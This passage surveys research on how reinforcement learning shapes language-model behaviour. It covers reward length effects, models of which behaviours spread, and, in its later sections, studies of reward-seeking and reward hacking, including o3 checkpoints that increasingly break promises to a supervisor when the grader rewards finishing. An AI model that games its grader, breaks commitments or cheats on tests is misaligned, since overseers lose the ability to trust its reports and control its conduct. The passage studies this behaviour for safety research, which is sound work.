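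This calculation assumes that training reaches the best policy, so measured effects may be smaller. Length can also change when no rater has any opinion about it. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two ways of turning a judge's scores into a reward. In one experiment, answers averaged 29.5 characters when the model was trained on the sum of the scores over all tokens, and 79.2 characters, close to the original length, when it was trained on the mean score per token. The KL divergence from the starting policy was 0.91 with the summed reward and 0.14 with the mean.

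If most tokens have negative scores, adding a token usually lowers the sum, so the model gains by stopping early. The tile robot that paced forever had the opposite incentive. Someone who saw only the model's short answers might conclude that the judge preferred brevity.

### What any reward amplifies

Several recent studies examine reinforcement learning in language models without regard to the source of the reward. Their results should also apply to rewards fitted to an expert's preferences, but the studies don't test how changing those preferences would change the policy.

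The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts which behaviours will spread during training from two measurements of the starting model: how common the behaviour is, and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. For each batch of training examples,

gain in log-weight = constant × (share of runs with the behaviour) × (average advantage)

The advantage is a run's reward relative to other runs on the same prompt, measured in standard deviations. A behaviour that occurs in 20% of runs with an advantage of 0.5 initially gains five times as much per batch as one that occurs in 1% of runs with an advantage of 2. The rare behaviour earns much more reward per run, but it occurs too seldom to make up the difference.

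As a behaviour becomes more common during training, its frequency increases faster. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this rich-get-richer dynamics. Two starting models that differ only slightly can therefore become less alike when trained on the same reward. According to the Beam report, a behaviour's initial frequency helped predict its final frequency, but some behaviours changed dramatically, and including the reward improved the predictions.

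*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also finds that the starting model matters a lot. The researchers tracked what training changed using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into individual features. The changes were small and gradual, and mostly affected formatting features. Directly adjusting those features recovered about 80% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that training mainly draws out what the model could already do, but this is disputed. The paper cites other work in which prolonged training extended the range of problems models could solve.

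### Learning to please the grader

An agent can also do everything its reward favours for a reason its designers didn't intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and acts on that. The grader is whatever process scores the model's output, such as a reward model fitted to people's preferences. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that follows the developers' intentions.

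Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward through behaviour the designers didn't intend. A model is reward-seeking without reward hacking if it considers faking its way past a software test but decides against it because a grader might notice. A simple game-playing agent that exploits a loophole is reward hacking without reward-seeking, since it has no concept of a grader.

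To tell the two kinds of model apart, Højmark and colleagues made copies of a model and trained them further on invented documents:

1. One copy learns from documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty.
2. Another copy learns from matching documents with the two preferences exchanged.
3. Both copies do the same task, in which they can finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.
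4. The difference between how often they break the promise shows how far their behaviour depends on what they have learned about the grader.

The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise:

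| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even without the documents. The documents about an honest grader made it keep its promise, although they also described the leadership as caring more about finishing the task.

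A broader test used harmless coding habits, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, versions from later in the run sided more with the grader when its preference conflicted with someone else's. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the leadership, the results changed comparatively little over the run. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, not just to whatever the documents said. The trend varied between tasks. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open models, to cheat on tests raised the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

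In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. This is evidence against assuming that every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker. It doesn't show that the o3 result was a fluke, because the two models and their training differ in many ways.

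None of these experiments varied an expert's preferences, but they complicate the question of how preferences determine a strategy. If two experts want opposite things, agents trained on their labels may behave in opposite ways while following the same strategy of doing what the grader rates highly. One expert's ordering can also lead to this strategy or a different one, even with the same training data. Fitting a preference ordering to the agent's choices, as Brown and Young did, could fail to distinguish the strategies unless the tests also changed what the agent had learned about the grader.

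### Why general strategies may spread

If reward-seeking does emerge, it would help to know which kinds of training encourage it. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), from Apollo Research with collaborators at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a mathematical framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and training pipelines. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study reward-seeking in particular, and hypothesizes that more varied training makes it more likely to emerge.

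Training on many environments could favor a general strategy of working out what the grader wants over tricks that each work in only one environment, even if the general strategy starts out much rarer or earns slightly less reward in each environment. Suppose training consists of 10,000 batches. If they all come from one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced in every batch. If they are spread evenly across 100 environments, each trick can be reinforced in only 100 batches, while the general strategy can still be reinforced in all 10,000.

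In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to dominate. The boundary is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. Varied training breaks accidental correlations, like the one between the coin and the end of the level, but it may therefore also favour an agent that has learned to look for the grader. Testing this with preferences would require fitting one reward to an expert's labels in a few environments and another to the same expert's labels in many, training an agent on each reward, and repeating Højmark and colleagues' test on both agents.
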